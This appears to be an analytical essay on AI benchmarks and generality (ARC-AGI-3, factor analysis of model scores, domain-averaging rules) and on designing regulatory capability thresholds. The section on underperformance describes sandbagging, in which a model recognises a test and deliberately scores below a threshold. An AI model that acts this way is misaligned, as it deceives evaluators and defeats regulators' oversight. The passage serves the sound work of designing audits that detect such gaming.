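OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model has saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that scores have reached the ceiling and the test can no longer separate better models. ARC Prize agrees but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", or artificial general intelligence. These statements are compatible because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and puzzle games with fixed rules and definite goals cover a small part of that range.

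ARC Prize says it warned at launch that saturation would not prove AGI, although it might now seem to be moving the target. It has also admitted that one of its predictions failed. It had expected models to need far more actions than people even when they solved a game, but Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

Astra's result is strong evidence that a language model can explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and win without instructions. This is a real advance on the models of March, but it does not make Astra superhuman in the strict sense, because Astra was compared with the median member of the public who finished each level, not with the best puzzle solvers.

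The result also does not establish that Astra learns efficiently in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by all relevant knowledge and experience, but the benchmark counts only actions during the test. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, it would have needed much more experience than the score suggests. OpenAI's page does not make clear whether it did.

### How new games become a narrow target

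The foundation's earlier tests show how practice on similar material can weaken a benchmark. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The official puzzles were secret, so models could not memorize the answers, but a developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this has probably happened, whether deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the cells by the benchmark's own colours, such as green for 3, even though the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

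ARC-AGI-3's private games use different mechanics from the public ones, which makes it harder to prepare for them by training on similar games. But the private and public games share a format, and lookalikes would have an automatic score and a fast simulator, the conditions under which AlphaZero's method worked so well. Practice games can also be made cheaply. Generating gg-bench's games with a model cost about a dollar each, and any method for producing new test games can produce training games too.

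Results for Opus 5 suggest that gains on ARC-AGI-3 may carry over only partly to other games. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. That score was statistically tied with those of two rivals, and the improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

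Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on one genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad result could be an accident, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The most likely explanation is a mixture of better general reasoning and better preparation for this kind of game, but one private test is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

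A win is weaker evidence of generality when a system has practiced on similar games. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar game, a winner had a 48% chance of being general because narrow systems won only 1% of the time. If practice raises that 1% to 20%, the chance falls to about 4%. Each game can be new to the system even though its developers know the format well. They can then train it to learn new games in that format, as they would train any other skill. Similarly, CadiaPlayer could play any game in its rule language but do nothing else.

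Astra is not narrow in that way, since it also writes software and proves theorems. It is still unclear how well its ability to learn new games extends beyond puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. An easy way to find out would be to run it on the 90 games that Ying and colleagues keep private, which come with written rules and often require timing, and compare its gain over older models on those games with its gain on ARC-AGI-3.

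## Measuring how broad a system's abilities are

Testing a system on unfamiliar games measures only how well it learns games. To judge how broad a system's abilities are, researchers must choose many kinds of task, decide what counts as doing each one well, and combine the results. Each choice can change the conclusion.

### Rating performance and generality separately

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework, Levels of AGI, that rates performance and generality separately. To count as general, a system has to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table shows the paper's ratings of some well-known systems as of September 2023.

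| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At or slightly above an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
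| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Chess and Go programs are at the top of the narrow column, and playing better could not move them into the general column. ChatGPT is in the general column even though it was only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at most tasks.

The two ratings are not fully independent. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so a system can be general at one level and narrow at the next. They judged the best language models of 2023 to be competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks. The models therefore count as competent narrow AI for those tasks and as "Emerging AGI" overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mentions only the narrow classification and wrongly concludes that the framework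 denied the models any level of AGI.

Morris and colleagues did not propose a test. They left open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether any should be compulsory. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, argues that existing tests still don't cover the full range of human cognition.

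Two columns are also too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and they grade it as they grade autonomy. Morris and colleagues would put a fully self-driving car, for example, in the narrow column with AlphaGo, even though driving involves reading signs, predicting what pedestrians will do and planning a route. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "Broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains. This helps, but someone still has to decide where each column begins.

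### Counting distinct tasks

An obvious way to measure generality is to count the tasks a system can do. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined this idea in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* while the EU was drafting its AI Act. They discuss a proposal by Nicolas Moës to classify a system as general-purpose if it could foreseeably do a broad range of tasks, such as ten or more, from an official list.

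No official list of tasks existed, and the candidate lists divide work very differently. O*NET, a database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements but only about 300 broader work activities, or about 65 statements per activity. A system that masters one activity could therefore score 1 on the short list and 65 on the long one. O*NET also lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tasks for language models, includes one as small as identifying the legal moves in a chess position.

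A chess engine could pass the ten-task test if the list of tasks were detailed enough. It can choose a move, list the legal moves, judge who is ahead, solve checkmate puzzles, find the blunders in a finished game, build an opening book, play endgames, play at high speed, play with a piece missing and suggest a draw, but all ten tasks depend on the same ability. If the list is so coarse that "playing games" is a single entry, a program that can learn hundreds of games gets no more credit than Chinook.

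Counting the tasks a system can do also requires a standard for how well it must do them. As Uuk and colleagues point out, a crude autocomplete program could in principle finish a complex report, but it would do so badly. However, a developer who wants to avoid regulation can have a system fall just short of the standard on a few tasks.

Uuk and colleagues also consider how easily a system adapts to new tasks. This measure is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, and it doesn't require regulators to list every task in advance. It can also reveal abilities beyond a product's advertised purpose. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon customized the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players could use the right prompts to get at its other abilities, which a count of the intended tasks would have missed.

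Measuring adaptability does not solve the problem of overlap, since ten new tasks can also depend on one ability. However, overlap may be visible in the scores. If two tasks draw on the same ability, systems that do well on one should usually do well on the other.

### Why language models' scores rise together

Language models' scores are correlated even across very different tests. A model that answers science questions better than other models is usually better at programming too. Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people and call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence.

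Researchers often study such patterns with principal component analysis. They first put all the tests on a common scale by turning each score x into

z = (x − m) / s,

where m is the average score on that test and s measures how widely the scores vary. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these standardized scores that differs most between models. The second captures as much as possible of the variation that remains, and so on.

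Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, applied the method to 33 language models and four tests. The first component explained 69% of the variation. If the tests had been unrelated, it would have explained about 25%, and if they had all ranked the models identically with the same spacing, 100%. When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share for four tests is

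(1 + 3r) / 4,

so 69% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. A model one standard deviation above average on one test should then be about 0.59 standard deviations above average on another.

Other studies have found similar patterns. Hobbhahn and colleagues report that Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) each found between one and three dominant factors in their factor analyses. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three components, related to general knowledge, reasoning and programming, explained 97% of the variation. The research organization Epoch AI relies on the same pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model.

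The likely cause is that developers train language models in similar ways on similar text. More computing power or better data usually makes a model better at nearly everything. Ruan and colleagues found that their measure of capability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. A new language model's score on one good test is therefore a reasonable guide to its scores on others.

A high score on the first component shows that a model is ahead of other language models on the chosen tests, but it does not mean that the model's abilities are broad. The analysis explains differences between models, so a task on which every model scores zero has no effect on the result. If none of the 33 models could plan a journey, for example, adding a test of journey planning would not change the first component.

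### Why the pattern does not extend to a chess engine

A correlation describes the group of systems it comes from and may not hold for others. Suppose researchers added a chess test to the four tests and found that it also had a correlation of 0.59 with the others, which is probably generous given how badly some recent models play. A language model two standard deviations above average at chess should then be about 1.2 above average at science questions. Stockfish would be much further above average at chess, so the same calculation would predict an outstanding science score, but it would score zero because it cannot read the questions.

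Predicting Stockfish's science score from its chess score fails because what makes it good at chess has no effect on its knowledge of science. The human correlation between chess skill and reasoning does not carry over to machines for the same reason. Adding Stockfish to the 33 language models would not fix the prediction. If Stockfish were five standard deviations above their average at chess and 2.5 below it at science, the correlation between the two tests would fall from 0.59 to about 0.15. Chess scores would then predict language models' science scores poorly, and Stockfish's predicted science score would still be above average.

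A language model can also depart from the pattern if its developers train it heavily for one task. QUEEN plays chess at nearly grandmaster level with the help of a chess network, but this is no reason to expect similar results in law. Training on a benchmark's own questions also raises one score without the usual improvement elsewhere. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the sets of models and benchmarks used in these studies are volatile, which can make the factors unstable and hard to interpret.

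If a system is known to be an ordinary language model, a few scores are good evidence about many of its abilities. Regulators most need this inference when nobody knows whether a system is general, but it is least reliable then, because assuming that the scores follow the usual pattern already assumes an answer to that question.

### Rating models on four cognitive domains

Two 2025 studies turn these ideas into procedures a regulator could use. Outside experts wrote them for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and neither study represents the Commission's position.

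Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a way to decide whether a model is general-purpose under the AI Act. They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, based partly on psychologists' theories of human intelligence, and select four domains:

- attention and search
- understanding and expressing ideas
- forming concepts and learning from examples
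- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out memory, planning, navigation, social interaction and several others to keep testing manageable, and concede that a different selection may be defensible.

The method uses ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a collection of over 16,000 questions. A language model follows written guidelines to rate how much each question demands of each ability. A long but simple word search, for example, might demand a lot of attention but very little reasoning. The method does not simply average benchmark results, because 80% on an easy test may show less ability than 40% on a hard one.

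To measure reasoning, evaluators group the questions by the level of reasoning they demand. They discard any question that demands more of another ability than of reasoning, so that a model doesn't fail a reasoning question because the text was too hard to understand. The model's reasoning score is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. If it gets 80% right at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its score is 4.

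Burden and colleagues then combine the domain scores x₁ to xₙ with one of three averages:

Arithmetic mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

Geometric mean = (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ).

The arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. The geometric mean penalizes weak domains, and the harmonic mean penalizes them more. Here are the results for 8 of the 15 models they examined:

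| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The choice of average hardly matters here, because each model is about equally good in every domain. The threshold matters much more, since eight of the 15 models reach an arithmetic mean of 3.5, four reach 4.0, and only o1 reaches 4.5. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities but think 4.0 fits the intuitive idea of a general-purpose model. They name GPT-4o as a model that qualifies, although it scores 3.90 in their table.

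They also suggest calibrating the scale on people, so that one person in 10^l could answer a question at level l. Only one person in 10,000 could then answer a level 4 question, which is a strange standard for ordinary competence. Directly checking a success rate of one in 100,000 would take about 100,000 people, so the researchers propose testing people on easier questions and extrapolating.

A more serious limitation is that all 15 models are language models. Babbage-002 scores badly because it is weak at everything, not because it is a specialist. The results therefore show that the method can separate strong language models from weak ones, which is mainly a difference in performance, but not that it can separate broad systems from narrow ones. A small DeepSeek model also outscored GPT-4o, which suggests that the score may depend more on skill at hard reasoning questions than on breadth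 of ability.

A chess engine would fail before the scoring step because the procedure first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether in words, in speech or through examples. This simple check probably does more than the scoring to exclude game programs.

### Comparing a weighted score with a reference model

Hobbhahn and colleagues address a different legal category, "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. They run a model on a set of benchmarks, weight the results using the first principal component, and compare the total with a reference model's.

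Their example uses four tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has very hard science questions, MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

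For GPT-4o this gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25, or 0.98. Without rounding the terms, the result is 0.99, which the researchers use as an illustrative threshold.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 93.9% | 1.78 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
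| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 15.2% | −1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Eight of the other 32 models score above GPT-4o. The weights in the formula look different, but the four tests contribute almost equally after adjusting for their different spreads. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a simple average as an alternative that would be easier to explain.

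The formula mostly keeps narrow systems below the threshold. A chess engine that scored zero on every test would get −5.25, and a system with perfect scores on any two tests and zero on the others would get at most 0.62, which is still too low. Perfect scores on three tests would be enough to pass, even with a zero on the fourth, so a model that could not write code could still qualify. That seems reasonable for a system that excels at everything else, but all four tests consist of short, self-contained problems. The researchers therefore recommend adding longer programming and machine-learning tasks.

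To save money, they also suggest testing in stages and stopping if a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro or, at a later stage, below 40% on GPQA or 45% on MATH. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and 95% on the other tests would have a total of about 3.6, higher than any of the 33 models, but it would be excluded at the first stage. An ordinary language model is unlikely to have such a profile. It would be easier to produce one by training a model to do badly on one test.

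The researchers describe the example as a proof of concept, and some of its data are clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it repeatedly ran out of space before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as doing better at hard mathematics than OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 73.0%. The researchers estimated a few missing results from the others, which may explain some of the oddities.

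Hobbhahn and colleagues found that adding random errors to the scores, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, left the ranking almost unchanged. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.966, which means that about 9 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. But errors of this size could still change whether a model close to the threshold passes. Mistral Large, for example, would have passed with 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA.

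Even with perfect data, the threshold would measure how a model compares with other models, not how broad its abilities are. This suits a legal category defined by the most advanced models, and the researchers recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months. But a model could lose its status after one of these updates without losing any of its abilities.

### How the rule for combining scores changes the result

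In both studies, different ways of averaging gave similar results because the models had similar strengths across the tests. The averaging method can matter a lot when a system is narrow. The table compares three hypothetical systems, each scored out of 100 in four domains.

| Rule | Narrow: 100, 10, 10, 10 | Broad: 30, 30, 30, 30 | Uneven: 90, 90, 90, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 32.5 | 30 | 70 |
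| Geometric mean | 17.8 | 30 | 52.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 12.9 | 30 | 30 |
| Minimum | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Domains with at least 25 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the narrow system above the broad one, so a threshold of 31 would include only the narrow system. A test of breadth should do the opposite. An average over Atari games has the same problem when one very large score dominates it.

The geometric mean puts the two systems in the right order because it rewards proportional gains, so doubling a score of 10 raises the mean as much as doubling a score of 50. Individual scores still need a cap, because a narrow system with 810 in one domain and 10 in the others would also have a geometric mean of 30. A single zero also makes the whole mean zero, so a text-only model that cannot process sound would get the lowest possible result if one domain were hearing.

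The minimum is the hardest rule for a narrow system to pass. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a strict version of it. Researchers group tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system's score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family:

F(family) = the lowest score on any test set in the family.

To reach a given level, the system must meet a separate threshold in every family, so a system at a high level has no serious weakness in anything the tests cover.

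But the minimum rule gives the uneven system the same score as the narrow one, even though the uneven system is very good in three of the four domains. Many real models are uneven. The language models that scored about 8% of the human median on new video games could also write software and answer questions about law. A minimum rule that included video games would have given them a very low overall score.

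Under a minimum rule, adding domains makes a broadly capable model more likely to miss the threshold. If the model has a 95% chance of passing each domain, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is about 81%. With 20 domains, that chance falls to about 36%. The rule is also easy to evade, because a developer needs to weaken a model in only one domain to keep it below the threshold.

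Counting the domains in which a system meets a moderate standard avoids most of these problems. If a system must score at least 25 in three of the four domains, the broad and uneven systems pass and the narrow one fails. Burden and colleagues suggest a similar three-out-of-four rule, partly because even the best models have occasional blind spots. They also give the example of requiring a pass in two or more domains, which would be easier for a specialist to meet.

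How well the count measures breadth depends on which domains are chosen. If the four domains were ordinary chess, chess endgames, chess puzzles and chess openings, Stockfish would score close to 100 in all of them and pass every rule in the table.

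## What a capability threshold is and how it can go wrong

A capability threshold is a stated level or kind of ability that triggers a duty or restriction once a system reaches it. Many other areas of policy use thresholds. In the United States, for example, banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and subjects anyone above that value to more scrutiny.

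A complete capability threshold has five parts, shown here for two hypothetical rules.

| Part | Rule about unforeseen uses | Rule about one known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find models that people could use in ways nobody has planned for | Stop AI from helping amateurs make biological weapons |
| Thing measured | The model | The model with the tools its users have |
| Measure | Number of domains in which it works competently | How many more novices pass a planning test with its help |
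| Level | Three of four domains | Twice as many as without it |
| Duty | Notify the regulator and publish test results | Add safeguards before release |

A threshold can be based on measurements of a model, a whole system or a developer. Testing a model in a poor harness can badly understate what people can do with it, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Measuring the developer is easier but usually worse. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a rule based on company size could miss a small firm, such as DeepSeek, that has an influential model, and cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out.

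### Compute thresholds, risk thresholds and bans

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from two alternatives. A compute threshold applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but it is only a proxy for what matters. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

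A model's abilities are a better guide to risk than its training compute, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold covers all of this in principle, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Suppose a regulator lets a model raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most 0.1 percentage points, and 50 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack. The model could then raise each group's chance of success by only about 0.002 percentage points. No practical test could detect such a small effect, and nobody knows whether the number of groups is 50 or 5.

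Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They noted in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in AI companies' safety frameworks.

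Crossing a threshold usually places conditions on an activity, but it can also trigger a ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that would prevent any training run above a compute limit. Restricting a model by mistake would do far more harm under such a rule than under a requirement to fill in a form, so the two rules may need thresholds set at different levels even if they use the same measure.

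### The gap between what matters and what regulators can measure

Most risks increase gradually, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but a threshold divides systems into two groups. If the threshold is 60, models that score 59 and 61 are subject to different rules despite being almost equally capable. Thresholds also tend to be based on whatever is easy to measure, even if it captures only part of the risk.

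Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. A regulator who wants to spare start-ups can use revenue or the number of employees, one who worries about misuse can test for the dangerous ability, and one who worries about widespread disruption can count users. The regulator should then check when the quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The number of users becomes known only after release, too late to impose a duty about training data. Test results arrive earlier, and an outside laboratory can often reproduce them. Verification matters because a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, as Bommasani and colleagues warn from experience with AI policy in New York.

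The wording of a threshold can widen the gap. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives two examples from rules on reporting accidents. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Testing for this would require listing every such obligation and deciding what a breach looks like in a developer's data. California's SB 53 instead sets clear numerical thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. But a data breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both.

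A capability threshold can describe the concern directly or set a score on a test. "Significant help with making weapons" describes the concern well, but two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model provides it. They are less likely to disagree about whether a model scores "at least 70% on this test", but a dangerous model could score 65%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same decision. That is a sensible minimum, though evaluators can all agree on a score even when the test measures the wrong thing.

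### How sure a regulator should be before acting

A false trigger occurs when a threshold covers a system it was not meant to cover, such as a chess engine under a rule for general systems. A miss occurs when it fails to cover a system it was meant to cover. Let F be the loss from a false trigger, including unnecessary tests, delays and products that small companies never launch. Let M be the loss from a miss, which is the harm the duty would have prevented minus the cost of complying with it. If the duty would not have prevented any harm, a miss causes no loss.

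Suppose a system has probability p of belonging to the target class, the group of systems the rule is meant to catch. Imposing the duty has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the system is outside the class. Leaving the system alone has an expected cost of p × M. Imposing the duty is therefore better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should act when p is above 50%. If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false trigger, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%.

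Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) attributes it to Pauker and Kassirer. In their version, F is the harm of treating a healthy patient and M is the benefit of treating a sick one. In computer science, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the classification with the lowest expected cost.

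The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a regulator who waits until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous is treating a miss as no worse than a false trigger.

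Nobody knows F or M precisely for AI, but a rough range is still useful. If a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false trigger, the cut-off is between 10% and 1%. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are severe or irreversible. Some regulators are disproportionately strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. In the formula, this amounts to making M grow faster than the number of deaths.

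### An illustrative screen

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 20 of 1,000 models belong to the target class. A test catches 90% of those 20 and clears 95% of the other 980, giving 18 hits, 2 misses and 49 false triggers. The table compares this test with other policies, assuming that M is 19 times F and leaving out the cost of testing.

| Policy | Hits | Misses | False triggers | Total cost |
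|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty for no model | 0 | 20 | 0 | 380F |
| Duty for every model | 20 | 0 | 980 | 980F |
| Test alone | 18 | 2 | 49 | 87F |
| Test, then closer assessment | 17 | 3 | 2 | 59F |
| Looser test, then closer assessment | 19 | 1 | 8 | 27F |

The test flags 67 models, but only 18 of them (27%) are in the target class. Most of the flags are wrong because the target class is so small. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* describes the same effect in medicine, where screening for a condition that affects 3 in 1,000 people produces more false positives than true ones. Still, 27% is well above the 5% cut-off, so imposing the duty on all 67 models is justified.

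That conclusion depends on how much worse a miss is than a false trigger. If it were only twice as bad, the cut-off would be 33%, and a flag alone would no longer justify the duty. Using the test alone would result in a loss of 53F, compared with 40F for having no rule.

A closer assessment can remove most of the false triggers. Suppose it identifies 17 of the 18 target models and clears 47 of the other 49. The extra miss costs 19F, but the regulator saves 47F on false triggers. If the assessment missed three of the 18, the extra misses would cost 57F, more than the 47F saved, and the regulator would do better to skip the assessment.

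Medical researchers have studied this arrangement too. *One or two serological assay testing strategy* modelled blood tests for hepatitis B and C. In one scenario, the first test cleared 90% of uninfected people and left 1,000 false positives. A second test, which cleared 99% of uninfected people, reduced these to 10. But *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that applying the second test only to positive results makes the combination more likely to miss real cases, because the second test cannot recover any that the first one cleared.

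The first test should therefore err towards flagging too many models. *International consensus guidance for general population screening for islet autoantibodies*, which concerns early diabetes, recommends fairly cheap, highly sensitive initial tests, followed by confirmation. In the table, the looser test catches all 20 target models but clears only 80% of the others, so 216 models go on to the closer assessment. If that assessment is as accurate as before, there are about 1 miss and 8 false triggers. The 149 extra assessments are worthwhile if each costs less than about a fifth of F.

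Bommasani and colleagues think compute thresholds, if regulators use them at all, may work best as this kind of easy-to-apply first filter. A second stage helps much less if it produces the same errors as the first. For example, if both stages use similar written questions, a model that hides its ability in one will probably hide it in the other.

### Choosing a measure to fit the purpose

A rule about unforeseen uses needs a measure of how broad a model's abilities are. Policymakers cannot test for harms they have not foreseen, but a model that is competent in many domains has more possible uses than one that can only play chess. Counting domains is therefore a suitable measure, even if none of the domains is dangerous in itself.

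A rule about one known harm does not need to measure breadth of capability. For example, evaluators can test directly whether a system helps with biological weapons. Requiring general capability as well would exempt a specialized but dangerous system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, acknowledge this weakness in their own definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks.

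A threshold that covers systems less than a year behind the best can also stop serving its purpose. Very few systems will meet it if progress stalls, and many will if progress speeds up. This makes sense for a rule about the leading developers but less sense for a rule about danger, because a model does not become safer when a better one appears.

Regulating some known harms does not require a capability threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) separates legal provisions that target what a system can do from those that target how people use it or what harm results. A government worried about unfair hiring, for example, can regulate every program that ranks job applicants, however simple it is.

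### Models that underperform and scores that become targets

A test shows what a model did under the test's conditions, which may be less than it can do. A poor harness can cause this by accident. Underperformance can also be deliberate, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to fail certain questions, or a model that recognizes a test could answer badly without its developer intending it.

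Suppose developers adjust 6 of the 18 target models caught by the illustrative screen so that they score just below the threshold. Misses would rise from 2 to 8 and the total cost from 87F to 201F. The number of flagged models would fall from 67 to 61, which a regulator could mistake for a fall in risk.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Benchmarks that developers use in advertising have the opposite problem, because practice can inflate their scores, as it probably did with the ARC puzzles. A threshold based on a popular benchmark could therefore also produce false triggers. A company may want a high score for advertising and a low one for the regulator, so a large difference between the two would be a good reason to investigate.

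Brundage and colleagues recommend that independent auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company prefers, and keep some of their methods private. Evaluators can also give a copy of the model a little extra training on the tested task. If its score rises sharply, the model probably had much of the ability already. These steps don't guarantee an honest result. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. Only the highest can rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two unachievable for now.

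Risk thresholds have a similar weakness, because companies have a reason to produce low risk estimates, and the uncertainty in those estimates makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, which makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate.

### The case against capability triggers

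Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous capabilities should not be the main trigger because they cannot reveal failures that nobody has thought of. They prefer compute, which regulators can express as a single number and use before a dangerous model exists. Their argument is strong against a short list of hazard tests but weaker against measures of breadth, which do not require anyone to name the harm in advance.

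Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal also depends on capability tests. They accept that better training techniques will let developers build equally capable models with less compute, making any fixed compute limit out of date. They therefore propose running a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the limit whenever a model reaches a given performance with less compute than before.

The objection that capability triggers come too late is partly right. Developers can test unfinished versions of a model during training, but they can't test it before training starts. If a duty has to apply before then, such as protecting the computers that will store the model, regulators have to base the trigger on planned training compute or a forecast of the model's capabilities. A capability threshold can still work for duties that apply before release, though a company may already be using the model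 internally by then.

Capability scores and compute figures are both open to dispute. Capability scores depend on the questions, the harness and the evaluator's skill. For compute, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the governments it discusses has an independent technical way to verify companies' training compute figures. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that current compute thresholds ignore inference, the computation a model does when people use it. Extra inference can improve a model's results without changing its training compute, so even an accurate training compute figure may be a poor guide to what the model can do.

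The remaining objection is cost. A cheap first screen helps, since evaluators in the example had to examine only 67 models closely instead of 1,000. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions to reduce the burden on companies that a threshold covers by mistake. But if a close assessment costs more than complying with the duty, as it might when the duty is only to notify a regulator, it would be cheaper to apply the duty to every model the first screen flags.

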